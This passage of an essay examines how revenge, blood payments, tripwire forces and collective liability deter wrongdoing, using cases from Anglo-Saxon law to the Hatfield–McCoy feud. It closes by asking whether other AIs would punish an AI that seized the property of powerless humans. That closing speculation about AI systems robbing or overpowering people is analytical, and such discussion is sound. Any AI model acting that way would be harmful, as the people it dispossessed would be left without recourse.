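The best-known reply to Gauthier is the philosopher David Lewis's *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). Lewis argues that forming the intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are separate acts, so the first can be right even if the second is wrong. The same officers can be benefactors for deterring an attack and wicked for being ready to massacre civilians, and nobody needs to combine these judgments into a single verdict.

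Lewis also thought the puzzle had nothing to do with American nuclear policy. After a large attack, a president would not know how many of his people would survive or how many weapons the enemy still had. A counterattack might disarm the enemy or stop the war, so he would never know that retaliating was pure vengeance. He could therefore intend to retaliate only if it seemed right at the time, and Lewis believed this was frightening enough to deter anyone.

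That second argument works best for a large nuclear power. Thorbjörn knew his son was dead, and a murdered man's family can rarely hope that revenge will save him. They may hope it will protect the rest of the family, but if the attacker is no longer a danger to anyone, they face the choice that Lewis said a president would never face.

Macintosh (2022) suggests that someone who would benefit from forming an intention may rationally change his aims to fit it. The farmer would have to start caring more about punishing robbers than about his 60 ounces. Lewis had considered a similar idea and replied that revenge would satisfy the new desire but still conflict with everything else the man wanted. Under Macintosh's proposal, the farmer would be much like Frank's angry Jones, except that he would have chosen to become that way.

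An attacker needs to know what the enforcer will do, and proving that retaliation is rational does not commit the enforcer to retaliating. Brams and Kilgour, who study deterrence with game theory, say that Gauthier's original calculation makes sense only if some prior commitment ensures that the defender carries out the threat.

### Allies who promise to fight

A weak state can ask a stronger one to retaliate for it. The ally's government will probably survive the attack, but it may have to risk its own cities for somebody else's. Treaties often leave the ally free not to retaliate. The North Atlantic Treaty, for example, lets each member decide what help is appropriate. Allies can also break their commitments, as France did when it abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938.

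The ally can make its promise more believable by stationing a few of its own soldiers where the attack would come. Such a "tripwire" force is too small to stop an invasion. Schelling asked what the 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin could do, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He expected their deaths to keep the United States from staying out, because its pride and reputation would be at stake.

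*Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), by Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward, reports two experiments in which hypothetical attacks on American troops abroad increased Americans' support for escalation only modestly. The pattern looked more like a desire for revenge than concern for the country's reputation. Hot Air's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018) reproduces survey results in which stationing troops in the victim's country raised support for intervention by about 3 percentage points. A few thousand soldiers had about the same effect as tens of thousands, while an alliance treaty added about 5 points.

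Two other experiments found that people disapproved more of a leader who backed down from a threat if the enemy had killed their own country's soldiers, 20 Americans in one experiment and four British pilots in the other. This supports Schelling, but disapproval in a survey may not force a government into a war. Voters would also have to think about what they would lose by fighting, and leaders can influence how humiliating a retreat seems.

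*The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) collects cases in which deaths did not lead to a larger war. The United States eventually withdrew its peacekeepers after losing men in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 men, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15%. The comparison with the Berlin garrison is imperfect because none of these men was guarding an ally in the same way.

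The Berlin case is weaker than Schelling thought. Archives opened since he wrote suggest that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev planned to invade West Berlin. If so, the garrison had no attack to deter. *The Truth About Tripwires* also compares Korea in 1949, when a substantial American force was present and the North did not attack, with Korea in 1950, when only a small force remained and the North invaded. Other things had changed by then, including Stalin's willingness to support an invasion.

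*Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017) used data since the Second World War and found that deterrence worked better when more American military power was on an ally's territory, and failed more often when more of it was nearby but outside that territory. This suggests that presence matters, but troops on the spot can also fight, so we cannot tell from this result how much of the effect comes from the prospect of their deaths. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a doctoral dissertation, defends the use of small forces and argues that nationalism obliges the defending state to respond.

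An attacker may also hope to win before the ally can respond. In a 2016 war game by the RAND Corporation, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals in about 60 hours. NATO governments would then have had to start a much larger war to get the territory back. A force big enough to slow the invasion makes a quick win less tempting, which is why *The Truth About Tripwires* recommends larger deployments. Larger deployments deter partly by denial, meaning they make the attack less likely to succeed, so deterrence depends less on what the ally decides afterwards.

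An attacker can try to avoid killing the troops whose deaths are meant to trigger retaliation. According to the encyclopedia article *Tripwire force*, Argentina ordered its troops to take the Falkland Islands in 1982 without causing British casualties, and they captured or bypassed the small garrison without using deadly force. Britain went to war without any deaths in the garrison to provoke it, but the garrison had still failed to deter the invasion.

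In January 2026, during a dispute over American threats to Greenland, seven European countries announced deployments to the region, reportedly totaling 36 people, including 15 from France, 13 from Germany and one from Britain. A group that small could not have stopped an American landing, and American troops could probably have detained all of them without firing a shot.

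## Setting the payment and deciding who owes it

Vengeful relatives and tripwire troops make retaliation more likely, but an attacker also weighs how severe it will be. He can only guess at the severity of revenge, because the avenger decides how far to go. A blood payment instead sets a penalty, in money or animals, that both sides can know in advance.

### What a life cost

King Æthelberht of Kent issued the earliest surviving English laws in about 600. Under these laws, as translated in the Kent Archaeological Society's *Æthelberht's Code, c.600 CE*, a killer owes 100 shillings. He must pay 20 at the open grave and the rest within forty nights. He also owes the king 50 shillings if the dead man was free. The code then sets payments for injuries, going down the body from the hair to the toenails.

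The Ames Foundation's *Aethelberht's Laws*, the outline for a Harvard seminar, converts these sums into livestock. A Kentish shilling was worth 20 silver pennies, and a sheep cost 5 pennies in tenth-century London.

| Wrong | Shillings | Sheep |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a nobleman | 300 | 1,200 |
| Killing an ordinary freeman | 100 | 400 |
| Killing a freed slave of the lowest rank | 40 | 160 |
| Destroying an eye or cutting off a foot | 50 | 200 |
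| Cutting off a thumb | 20 | 80 |
| Knocking out a front tooth | 6 | 24 |
| Punching someone on the nose | 3 | 12 |

The prices date from three centuries after the code, so the sheep counts are only a rough guide. The 100 shillings are also uncertain, because an older translation, at Fordham University, gives them as half the price of a man, which would double the full payment. The Ames Foundation doubts that an ordinary freeman could find 400 sheep, or that many families could, and asks whether anyone really paid such amounts. If killers usually settled for less, attackers would have had that smaller sum in mind.

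The Icelandic list of payments to relatives totals just over fifteen marks, or about 120 ounces of silver. In *Eyrbyggja saga*, Thorolf received twelve ounces for each of his dead slaves, so a free man's death cost roughly as much as the deaths of ten slaves. In Somalia, the 100 camels due for a killing are worth about $50,000 at the valuation in the elders' survey, which few herders could pay alone.

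### When the payment becomes a fee

In the silver example, a killer who gains 40 ounces and always has to pay 100 loses 60 ounces overall. His wealth makes no difference if he kills for silver, but it matters a great deal if he kills out of hatred or pride.

If two men would each give a tenth of their property to be rid of a rival, the same payment can deter one and not the other. A man who owns 200 ounces would give 20, so having to pay 100 stops him. A man who owns 2,000 ounces would give 200, so he kills his rival and promptly pays the 100. For him, the payment is only a fee for killing. A payment of 250 ounces would deter him, but the poorer man could never pay that much.

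A Roman story shows how this could happen with small wrongs. The Twelve Tables, Rome's law code of the fifth century BC, set a fixed payment of 25 copper coins for minor assaults. Prices later rose until the sum was trivial. A rich man called Lucius Veratius is supposed to have amused himself by slapping strangers in the street while a slave followed with a purse and paid each of them on the spot. Magistrates then gave up the fixed sum and had assessors value each insult separately.

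Letting heirs refuse the silver and take revenge can also stop a rich man from buying a killing cheaply, but bargaining may bring the payment down. *Deterrence of Wrongdoing in Ancient Law*, by Parisi, Pi and colleagues, presents an economic model of these rules in which the settlement depends on how hard the victim's side can bargain. Suppose the attacker gains 40 ounces and retaliation in kind would do him harm worth 100. The two sides will settle between those figures. If they bargain equally well, he pays 70, and the chance of enforcement must exceed 57% to deter him. If he had to pay the full 100, it would only need to exceed 40%. A frightened widow may get barely more than 40, which would deter him only if enforcement were almost certain.

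The Bible banned ransom for murder, so a rich killer could not pay to escape punishment. According to *Blood Vengeance in Ancient Near Eastern Context*, the ban covered manslaughter too, and one scholar has traced biblical criminal law to the belief that human life has a unique value.

Somali groups agree on rates with one another and can raise them when killings become more frequent. Suppose enforcement succeeds 60% of the time, and a dispute over wells raises the gain from a killing from 40 ounces to 70. A payment of 100 ounces costs the killer only 60 on average and no longer deters him, while a payment of 120 costs him 72 and does. Raising the rate works less well if killings have increased because groups have stopped paying, since a group that will not hand over 100 camels is unlikely to hand over 120.

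### Lower payments for weaker victims

Most of these laws graded the payment by the victim's rank. In Kent Archaeological Society's *Concerning Laws of the Mercians, probably 9th century*, an ordinary freeman is worth 200 shillings, a thegn (a landholding noble) six times as much, and the king six times as much as a thegn. Whoever killed the king also owed the people an equal sum for their loss. Æthelberht's code sets no price for a king, presumably because killing one meant war.

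The payment also depended on ethnic origin, land and sex. The sixth-century Salic code of the Franks set it at 200 gold coins for a free Frank and 100 for a Roman landowner. Kent Archaeological Society's *Laws of the Northumbrians, mid-10th century* lists 220 shillings for a Welshman with a hide of land (roughly enough for one household), 80 for one with half a hide and 70 for one with no land. Somali custom has usually set 50 camels for a woman, half the payment for a man.

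A low payment is most harmful to people who also have trouble enforcing it. Suppose a killer gains 40 ounces whoever his victim is. The payment for a freeman is 100 ounces, and his family collects it 60% of the time, so killing him costs 60 ounces on average, which is more than the killer gains. The payment for a freed slave is 40 ounces, as in the Kentish ratio, and he has few relatives, so somebody collects it only 10% of the time and killing him costs 4 ounces on average. At these odds, the payment for the freed slave would have to be 600 ounces to protect both men equally.

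Lawmakers had a practical reason to do the opposite. A payment has to satisfy people who could otherwise take revenge, and a nobleman's relatives could do far more damage than a freed slave's. If the law had offered the nobleman's relatives only the ordinary 100 shillings, they might have refused it and fought. Graded payments helped keep the peace between families by following the existing balance of power, but this gave the poorest people little protection.

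### Why people moved from revenge to payment

*The Genesis of Liability in Ancient Law* (Parisi, 2000) describes four phases in the history of these rules. At first, victims retaliated as they saw fit. Custom then limited them to inflicting as much harm as they had suffered, as in "an eye for an eye". Later, victims and wrongdoers could agree on a payment instead of retaliation, and finally the law fixed the amount.

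The limit on retaliation was valuable because unlimited revenge can leave both sides worse off. Fon and Parisi, in *Revenge and Retaliation*, model two men who each gain by harming the other. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the victim of an all-out attack loses 100 ounces, and the victim of a milder one loses much less. The stronger man gains 80 ounces from an all-out attack and the weaker man gains 60. Each gains by attacking as hard as he can, whatever the other does. If both do, the stronger man ends up 20 ounces behind and the weaker man 40.

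A rule could allow anyone who suffers more harm than he inflicted to strike again until the harms are equal. Each man then knows that he will suffer as much harm as he inflicts. In the model, the stronger man now attacks at 40% of full strength, and the weaker man matches him. Each loses 16 ounces. The stronger man gains 32 and the weaker man 24, so both are now better off. If the weaker man gained less than 40 from an all-out attack, he would never start a fight. Violence falls by more than half but does not disappear, because the model assumes that both men profit from it.

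Payment could improve on this. Suppose a man has cut off his neighbour's hand, and the neighbour may cut off his in return. The neighbour would give up his revenge for as little as 30 ounces, and the offender would pay up to 90 to keep his hand. Any sum in between leaves both better off, once people are rich enough to pay it. Parisi and colleagues find such bargains wherever law allowed equal retaliation. The Twelve Tables permitted retaliation for a maimed limb only if the two sides had failed to settle. The rabbis of the Talmud asked what should happen when a blind man put out somebody's eye, and concluded that by "an eye for an eye" the Bible must have meant the value of an eye.

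But allowing a bargain that suits both sides after an injury may make the injury more likely. The offender in this example would have lost a hand under the old rule and now loses at most 90 ounces. Parisi and colleagues accept that bargaining weakens deterrence in this way.

The four phases also oversimplify the history. Zdybel, in *Coexistence of Retribution and Compensation in Early Law* (2025), points out that anthropologists have often found revenge and payment in the same society. Which one people used depended on how closely the two sides were connected. Groups with few ties to each other took revenge, while groups that traded or intermarried were more likely to pay. Close families used punishment rather than payment, but in milder forms such as shunning or expulsion.

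Zdybel explains this pattern with a game-theoretic model. Between strangers, harsh revenge builds a reputation that discourages other predators. Neighbours have less need of such a reputation, so they can accept payment instead. Between brothers, payment achieves little because each cares about the other's losses, so only some other penalty can deter them.

The Mentawai fit the last part of this. *How justice works in a small-scale society* reports that offenders were less likely to pay when they and their victims were related. When people explained why a payment had been unusually high or low, a quarter of them mentioned kinship. The Iraqi villagers who accepted blood payment from American soldiers fit the model less well, since the two sides were very distant. However, the killings were accidental, and a local mediator connected the two sides.

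Even when offenders pay compensation, people usually want them to lose more than the victim lost. *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society* (2026) reports four experiments with 74 Mentawai and 600 American adults. Participants wanted victims to receive the same kind of thing they had lost. They also demanded a further penalty, which was higher if the offender had acted on purpose or had done it before.

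Most of the deterrence comes from that extra penalty. A thief who only has to return what he took cannot lose by stealing, even if his victims catch him every time. Æthelberht's code made a man who robbed another freeman pay three times the value. In the Book of Exodus, a thief who still has the stolen sheep pays back two, but four if he has killed or sold it. Parisi and colleagues explain differences of this kind by the chance of detection, since a thief is harder to catch once he has eaten the animal.

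But the participants considered more than deterrence. They wanted a harsher punishment when the victim had suffered more, even if the offender had gained no more. In the silver example, the penalty needed to deter a man who gains 40 ounces is the same whether his victim loses 50 or 500. People who set penalties by the victim's loss may therefore punish some wrongs more than deterrence requires and others too little. The experiments measured opinions about imagined offences, so they do not show what a family would accept from a man it feared.

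### When killing costs less than injuring

In Kent, anyone who destroyed a man's genitals owed him 300 shillings, three times the price of a man. If the attacker then killed him and owed only for the death, he would pay 150 shillings, including the king's share. Nobody knows whether any attacker noticed this, or whether a court would have let him pay the smaller sum.

English common law later had a similar gap that affected far more people. By the early nineteenth century, an injured person's claim for damages ended when he died, and his relatives had no claim of their own for his death. In *Baker v Bolton* (1808), a stagecoach overturned, injuring a man and his wife, and she died about a month later. The court allowed him damages for the loss of her company until she died, but none for the loss of it afterward.

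Deliberate killers still faced hanging, so the rule mattered most for carelessness. A railway company that crippled a passenger might owe him hundreds of pounds, but it owed his family nothing if the same accident killed him. The company therefore had more reason to prevent injuries than deaths.

Juries used an old rule called the deodand as a partial remedy. It required the owner of a thing that had caused a death to forfeit it, or its value, to the Crown. After a train crash near Sonning killed several passengers in 1841, an inquest jury set the forfeit for the engine and trucks at £1,000. The threat of such sums might have made railways more careful, but the law gave the families no right to the money.

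In 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and passed the Fatal Accidents Act, known as Lord Campbell's Act. The Act let a dead victim's executor sue for the benefit of his wife, parents and children if the victim could have sued had he lived. This restored part of what a murdered Icelander's heirs once had, although the family could collect damages but had no right to take revenge.

The courts soon limited these damages to the money the relatives had lost. A careless company might therefore owe a great deal for killing a father who earned a good wage, but very little for killing an infant or a frail grandmother, even if their families grieved as much. The victim's own claim generally ended with his death until a 1934 law let it pass to his estate. Both remedies require survivors or an estate, which is one difficulty with using damages to deter an AI catastrophe.

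### Making the wrongdoer's group pay

Under Æthelberht's code, a killer must pay with his own money, but if he leaves the country, his relatives owe half the price. This is collective liability, in which a whole group must pay, or suffer revenge, for what one member did.

Making the killer's family share the payment helps when nobody can catch him or when he is too poor to pay. But it can also leave him paying very little. Suppose he gains 40 ounces by a killing, and the 20 men of his family, including him, divide the payment of 100 equally. Each pays 5, so he finishes 35 ahead while his relatives lose 95 between them. In a Somali group of 1,200 men, he would hardly notice his share.

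The killer is deterred only if his relatives make him regret what he has cost them. They often can, because they know him, see him daily and can refuse to help him. Nakao and Chai (2011) give examples in *Criminal conflict as collective punishment*. Among the Nyakyusa of Tanzania, a husband who could not find his wife's lover might kill any man from the lover's village, and villages banished adulterers and thieves for bringing misfortune on their neighbours. Inuit around Point Barrow in Alaska were wary of quarrelsome men, stopped supporting persistent troublemakers, and expelled them if necessary.

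Nakao and Chai also consider two other explanations for punishing a whole group. One is that avengers may not know which member was guilty. That alone does not explain why they target the group, since victims who know only that an attacker was tall do not take revenge on tall people. The other is that avengers may hope to hurt the guilty member by harming people he loves. Nakao and Chai found only one clear case of this. Group policing fits more of their examples, but they chose those examples to illustrate the argument and did not count how often group policing worked.

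The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin published a model of this in 1996. In it, people deal mostly with their own group and sometimes with another. They know how members of their own group have behaved but cannot tell members of the other group apart.

Peace between the groups can then last in two ways. In one, everyone stops cooperating with the other group for a time if any of its members cheats. Fear of this keeps people honest, but a single offence or misunderstanding can set the two groups against each other. In the other, the victim's group does not retaliate and trusts the cheat's own group to punish him, so the punishment falls on the offender and hardly anyone else.

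Fearon and Laitin thought this second arrangement helped explain why neighbouring ethnic groups fight so rarely. The arrangement depends on each group believing that the other disciplines its own members. A powerful group may have little reason to punish a member who robs someone from a weak group, because the weak group can do little in response.

After 1066 the Norman kings of England used collective liability to protect their own people. The Normans were a small minority among people who hated them, and according to a twelfth-century royal treasurer, the English ambushed and killed them in woods and lonely places. A victim's relatives might be across the Channel, and the neighbours did not want to help find the killers.

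When a Norman was killed, William the Conqueror gave the victim's lord five days to produce the killer. If the lord failed, he owed the king the murdrum fine of 46 marks of silver, or about £31. The people of the hundred, the local district, owed whatever he could not pay. At 30 pennies for an ox, the price in the London lists, the full fine would have bought about 245 oxen.

The fine gave English villagers a reason to stop an ambush or hand over the man responsible, even if they sympathised with him. Norman officials presumed that any unidentified victim was Norman unless the locals could prove otherwise, so hiding the victim's identity did not help. According to one twelfth-century account, the king kept 40 of the 46 marks and the victim's relatives received 6, so the fine was intended much more to deter than to compensate.

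No one knows how many Normans the murdrum fine saved. It also gave poor English villages a reason to hide a body or drag it into the next hundred. By the 1170s Normans and English had intermarried so much that officials could seldom tell them apart, so they charged the fine for most secret killings of free people. Parliament abolished it in 1340.

Larger groups tend to police their members less well. Parisi and colleagues compare a band of a dozen people, where the loss of one man hurts everyone, with a rich tribe of hundreds whose members barely know each other. Each person in the larger tribe bears only a small share of the penalty, so he has little reason to restrain a distant cousin. Parisi and colleagues think this helps explain why many legal systems moved towards making individuals liable for their own wrongs.

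King Edmund, who ruled England from 939 to 946, let a killer's relatives either help him raise the full payment within twelve months or abandon him. If they abandoned him and gave him no food or shelter, the victim's family could take revenge only on him. Any relative who later helped him lost all his property to the king and became a target of revenge too. A man who expected his family to abandon him had more reason not to kill, but if they did abandon him, the victim's family might never receive the payment.

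### When the wrongdoer cannot pay

An attacker can lose only what he has. If he owns 50 ounces of silver and stands to gain 40, the chance of enforcement has to exceed 80% to deter him, however large a payment the law sets. If he owns 30, he comes out ahead even if he always has to hand over everything. A man who already owes more than he could ever pay loses no more silver by killing somebody else.

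The Salic code had a procedure for killers who had given up all their property and still owed money. The killer first brought twelve men to swear with him that he had nothing left. He then gathered earth from the four corners of his house, threw it over his shoulder onto his nearest relatives, and jumped over his fence barefoot in his shirt. The relatives then owed the rest, and a relative too poor to pay could throw the earth onto a richer one. If they could not pay either, the killer was taken to four assemblies in turn, and if nobody there would pay for him, he was put to death.

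Other laws let creditors take a debtor's labour or freedom. Under the Twelve Tables, a creditor could sell a man into slavery for an unpaid debt, and could kill him if nobody bought him. Parisi and colleagues argue that criminal law developed partly to deal with people too poor for compensation to deter. Prison, flogging and execution can deter a man who owns nothing, but they give his victim's family no money, so someone else usually has to pay for enforcement.

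A law of King Æthelstan, Edmund's brother and predecessor, tried to deal with such men before they did harm. If a man had no lord and nobody could get justice from him, his relatives had to settle him in a home and find him a lord at the public assembly. If they did not do so by the set day, he became an outlaw, and anyone who met him could treat him as a thief.

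## Hitting the right target and ending the feud

A law that lets anyone kill an outlaw depends on how well people decide who is an outlaw. Every threat in a feud system has the same weakness. A man with forty armed cousins can demand 100 ounces of silver from a neighbour for a theft. The neighbour has just as much reason to pay if there was no theft, and so gains nothing by staying honest.

Only the extra cost of attacking can deter a man, so the threat works if

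(chance of paying if guilty − chance of paying if innocent) × payment > his gain.

In an earlier example, the guilty had a 60% chance of having to pay and the innocent had a 30% chance, so a payment of 100 ounces added only 30 ounces to the expected cost of an attack that gained 40. Suppose people now wait for a court to rule, and the chances become 90% for the guilty and 10% for the innocent. The same payment then adds 80 ounces to the expected cost of the attack.

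### Taking away the wrongdoer's friends

A court without police can still affect who turns up to fight. Suppose two men in a quarrel can each call on ten friends. If everyone comes, the two sides are equally strong, whoever is in the right. But if seven of the loser's friends stay home after the verdict, the winner has ten friends against three. A man who makes a false claim and loses in court will be outnumbered in the same way.

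In Iceland, an outlaw's friends had good reasons not to fight for him. Helping him was illegal, and Friedman adds that anyone who fought for him could expect further lawsuits and would probably lose them. If that supporter then refused to pay damages, the relatives of everyone he had injured would join the other side. Still, Hrafnkell lost his case because a crowd kept him away from the court, and an innocent man would have lost in the same way.

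The Romanichal, the major Romany group in Britain, have no formal court. If someone has broken the community's norms and will not make amends, the victim's friends back him in a fight, and the offender's friends do not back the offender. This probably works best when everyone already knows what happened. The Vlach Rom, the main Romani group in the United States, do have a community court, the *kris*, but they also use the official legal system to make trouble for their opponents in feuds. Police who don't know who is in the right can end up helping whoever calls them first.

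Somalis assemble a court for each dispute and apply customary law. The judges cannot enforce their verdicts themselves, but neighbours and potential allies respect the verdicts enough to consider them when choosing sides.

It also helps if everyone knows who did the killing. *Reflections on Early Medieval Violence* (Halsall, 1999) describes a Frankish law that let a householder kill an intruder but required him to display the body. Another Frankish law tripled the fine for a killer who hid the body or threw it down a well. The Lombards in Italy punished killings at night more heavily. Hiding a killing suggested that the killer had no good reason for it. It also made the victim's relatives more likely to take revenge on the wrong person, whose own relatives would then have a real grievance.

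### When a killing closes the case

Suppose each killing has a 20% chance of provoking another. A single killing then leads to 1.25 deaths on average, counting the first. If the chance is 90%, the average is ten deaths. Few people will enforce a claim if they expect it to lead to that many deaths.

Halsall argues that chains of this kind were uncommon in western Europe in the centuries after Rome fell. He distinguishes feud from what he calls customary vengeance. In a feud, each killing justifies the next, and a family that accepts payment may only be waiting until it is strong enough to fight. Under customary vengeance, the injured family made a public show of its anger and its right to revenge. This usually led an official, a churchman or neighbours to arrange a payment. If the offender refused to pay, the family could lawfully kill him, though in sixth-century Gaul the local count or judge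 first had to rule in its favour. The offender's relatives had no right to avenge him, so the dispute ended with his death.

One of the best-known cases from Gaul fits this account only partly. Chramnesind defied a tribunal by attacking the household of his enemy Sichar, and lost half the compensation it had awarded him. According to Gregory of Tours, the bishop who recorded the quarrel, Chramnesind received the rest and the two men became friends. Then Sichar, drunk at dinner, remarked that the money had made Chramnesind rich. Chramnesind killed him and hung the body on a fence post to show that the killing was rightful vengeance. Halsall does not count this as a feud, but the payment had clearly not settled the matter.

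Much of the other evidence consists of laws, which are better evidence of what rulers wanted than of what people did. In 802 Charlemagne tried to ban vengeance altogether and make victims' relatives accept payment. King Edmund's code let a killer's family abandon him, and it outlawed any avenger who attacked them after they had done so. Edmund probably needed this rule because avengers did not always leave such relatives alone.

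Payment ends a dispute most easily when the offender admits he was wrong. A man who thinks he is innocent has a reason to refuse even a small sum, because paying may make him look like an easy target for extortion. Icelanders dealt with this by arbitration, which is what Thorbjörn had wanted from Hrafnkell. Both sides agreed to accept the decision of someone prominent and powerful, so paying what he ordered did not look like weakness, and refusing made an enemy of him.

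Romani in eastern Europe may ask a respected person to decide a dispute on the spot so that they don't have to convene a court. Among the Nuer of South Sudan, a mediator called the leopard-skin chief helps settle blood feuds, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Does the Idea of a Segmentary System Help to Explain Political Conflict?* (2018).

Limits such as "an eye for an eye" give both sides a point at which they are even, but they work poorly if each side counts its own losses more carefully than the other's. The biblical cities of refuge instead set an end date, so neither family had to admit that it had backed down. The Book of Numbers required a man whom the congregation found to have killed by accident to stay in the city until the high priest died. The avenger could kill him if he left before then, but after the priest's death he could go home safely.

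### How violent was the Hatfield–McCoy feud?

Many people know feuding from the story of the Hatfields and the McCoys, two families on the border between West Virginia and Kentucky. In *Hatfields & McCoys, Revisited*, the historian Waller went to the county archives and found that the conflict lasted twelve years, from 1878 to 1890, rather than the decades of killing in the legend. Five of those years had no incidents, and she could identify no more than 12 victims. Most members of both families stayed out of it, and some McCoys sided with the Hatfields.

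The feud began when Ranel McCoy accused Floyd Hatfield of stealing a hog. He took the accusation to a justice of the peace, and Floyd was acquitted. According to a Southern Changes review of Waller's book on the feud, both families obeyed the verdict. Two of Ranel's nephews later killed a witness from the trial, and a Hatfield judge accepted that they had acted in self-defence.

In 1882 three McCoys shot and stabbed Ellison Hatfield in an election-day fight. A party led by Anse Hatfield seized them on their way to jail, waited to see whether Ellison would live, and killed all three when he died. The McCoys responded by going to a Kentucky court, which issued warrants for the killers but did nothing else. Five years passed without violence.

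Then a lawyer who had lost a land case to Anse Hatfield persuaded a new governor of Kentucky to offer rewards for the killers. A Kentucky posse crossed into West Virginia and captured a Hatfield supporter. Other supporters burned Ranel's house and killed two of his adult children, and posses and bounty hunters kept up the fighting. Friedman, who relies on Waller, thinks the feud would have ended with four deaths if the governor had not revived it.

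The five quiet years show that a family could leave a killing unavenged for that long, but not that the system worked, because men who had killed three prisoners went unpunished. The death toll depends on which killings one counts. Friedman attributes six directly to the conflict between the families. Chapter 16, a Tennessee literary publication, reports a toll of up to two dozen over 25 years in its review of another book about the feud.

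Other places were probably much more violent. A reader of Friedman's essay mentions a British observer who reported that up to a third of the men in parts of northern Albania died in revenge killings in the early twentieth century. The figure is second-hand, but Halsall accepts that highland Albania, saga Iceland and the Bedouin of Cyrenaica, in eastern Libya, had true feuds. He attributes the difference to the lack of a higher authority strong enough to stop them.

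### Fear of the next revenge

If both sides know that revenge will follow, they may fight less. In *The Paradoxes of Revenge in Conflicts*, Amegashie and Runkel (2008) model two sides that repeatedly compete for something valuable, such as land. The more damage a side has suffered, the more it enjoys winning, although the memory of the damage fades over time.

In their numerical example, each side would put 5 units of effort into fighting if neither wanted revenge. If both want revenge, but each fixes its plans beforehand and ignores how the other will respond, their efforts rise without limit. If each side instead foresees that any harm it does today will bring retaliation later, fighting can settle at about 0.07, 0.16 or 8.1 units. Fear of revenge can therefore almost end the fighting, but it can also leave both sides fighting harder than if neither wanted revenge. The model does not determine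 which will happen.

Amegashie and Runkel suggest the Hatfields and McCoys as an example of people who ignored future retaliation. They rely on the legend that the families took turns attacking each other for almost forty years, which the court records contradict.

Fear of revenge also matters less to someone who can disable his enemy. *Conflict under Incapacitation and Revenge* presents a two-period model in which the stronger side can prevent the weaker from taking revenge. When the two sides are equally strong, fighting in the model becomes less intense over time.

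Experiments have produced both restraint and escalation. In *I Dare You to Punish Me*, Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2012) gave 96 students €20 each and put them into groups of four. Each student could pay €1 into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally, so everyone did best if the others paid. The students could then fine one another over five rounds, paying 10 cents for every 30 cents taken away. They could see who had fined them and fine that person back.

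The researchers called it a vendetta when one student fined another, the other retaliated, and the first struck again. They repeated the game three times with new groups and counted 71 vendettas, about one per group each time. Students who took part in vendettas finished with €10.44 on average, compared with €17.05 for those who never did.

A vendetta was much less likely when the first fine was deserved. One followed 23% of the time when a student who had paid into the pot fined one who had not, compared with about half the time after other fines. These students had no court, but they could all see who had paid. People who know they did wrong seem more willing to let a punishment end the matter, which is another reason to establish the facts before anyone retaliates.

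An earlier experiment by Nikiforakis and Engelmann produced only 0.03 vendettas per group. Its players could spend all their remaining money on a single punishment, so starting a quarrel was much more dangerous. Most players avoided vendettas by not punishing anyone, which also protected those who had cheated.

### Fights that spread through families

The duty to help relatives gives a victim enforcers, but it can also turn a quarrel between two men into a fight between thousands. Moscona, Nunn and Robinson (2020), in *Segmentary Lineage Organization and Conflict in Sub-Saharan Africa*, tested this on 145 African ethnic groups. In 74, people belonged to segmentary lineages, which are branches of a family tree that also shape politics and where people live. Cousins can stay out of a quarrel between two brothers, but when a man quarrels with a distant cousin, everyone on his branch is expected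 to support him against everyone on the cousin's.

Between 1997 and 2014, the territories of these 74 groups had about twice as many deadly incidents as those of the other 71, after allowing for differences such as country and geography. Moscona and colleagues also compared places close to the borders between neighbouring groups, where land and climate are similar. They found more conflict on the lineage side, although the difference was smaller.

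The difference was greatest for conflicts that killed more than 100 people. It was also greater for retaliatory fights, those between opponents who had fought in the previous few months. Conflicts in lineage societies also lasted longer, but there was only weak evidence that they started more often, which suggests that the main problem is ending fights.

The result also weakens the case for deterrence. If fear of a man's many relatives prevented attacks, fewer conflicts should have started in lineage societies, and Moscona and colleagues found no sign that fewer did. Fear may have prevented some attacks while men who had relatives to back them started as many others. The data also include wars against governments, which family arbitration was never meant to settle. Where a group's territory contained a capital city, lineages made no detectable difference, perhaps because state institutions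 are stronger there.

### Signs that a system is failing

Some refusals to pay after a verdict are normal, as among the Mentawai. It is a warning sign, though, if a man who refuses can still find people to eat with him, trade with him and fight for him, because then nothing enforces the ruling.

Revenge on relatives who had nothing to do with the wrong is another sign. Making a family share a payment can give it a reason to restrain its members, but killing whichever relative is easiest to reach often does not. Moscona and colleagues quote an anthropologist who describes how a tribe in Yemen may avenge a killing on a quite different section of the killer's tribe. A man in that section faces the same danger no matter how peacefully he lives, and he may never have met the killer he was supposed to restrain.

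Verdicts can also depend on which side is stronger instead of who is guilty, as about half of the Somali elders in the earlier survey expected to some degree. One can check for this by comparing similar cases in which the stronger side was the accuser with those in which it was the accused. Suppose a strong man has to pay 10% of the time and a weak man 70% of the time, whether or not they did anything wrong. Guilt then doesn't change either man's chance of paying, so the threat deters neither. Raising the payment from 100 ounces to 1,000 would not change that, but it would make false accusations against the weak man more profitable for the strong one.

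## Would other AIs punish an AI that harmed humans?

If AI systems become far more capable than people, humans could be the weaker side in almost every dispute with them. Humans could not win a fight, and once AIs do every job better and more cheaply, people might be unable to sell their labour. They could still own a great deal, including land, shares and the data centres that AIs run on. These owners could do little to deter an AI from taking their property. Other AIs might deter it, since some would be strong enough to punish it, but they would need a reason to act for people who had little to offer them.

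### Retirees in a country run by AIs

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether future machines will share human values. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* he points out that people already live peacefully alongside foreigners who value different things, because trade, contracts and law don't require agreement on much else. He also compares humans living among far more capable machines to someone choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so he hardly cares whether the locals want them. He mainly wants a country where the laws that protect the locals from one another also protect him.

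The comparison assumes that the locals will keep applying their law to him. Humans would be a powerless minority, and a majority can often gain by robbing one. Defenders of Hanson's view say that two things hold majorities back and would also restrain AIs. Anyone planning such a robbery has to recruit others, and the more of them he approaches, the more likely one is to report him. After a majority has robbed one minority, each of its members also has to wonder whether he will belong to the next. Sympathy restrains people too, but nobody can be sure that AIs would feel any.

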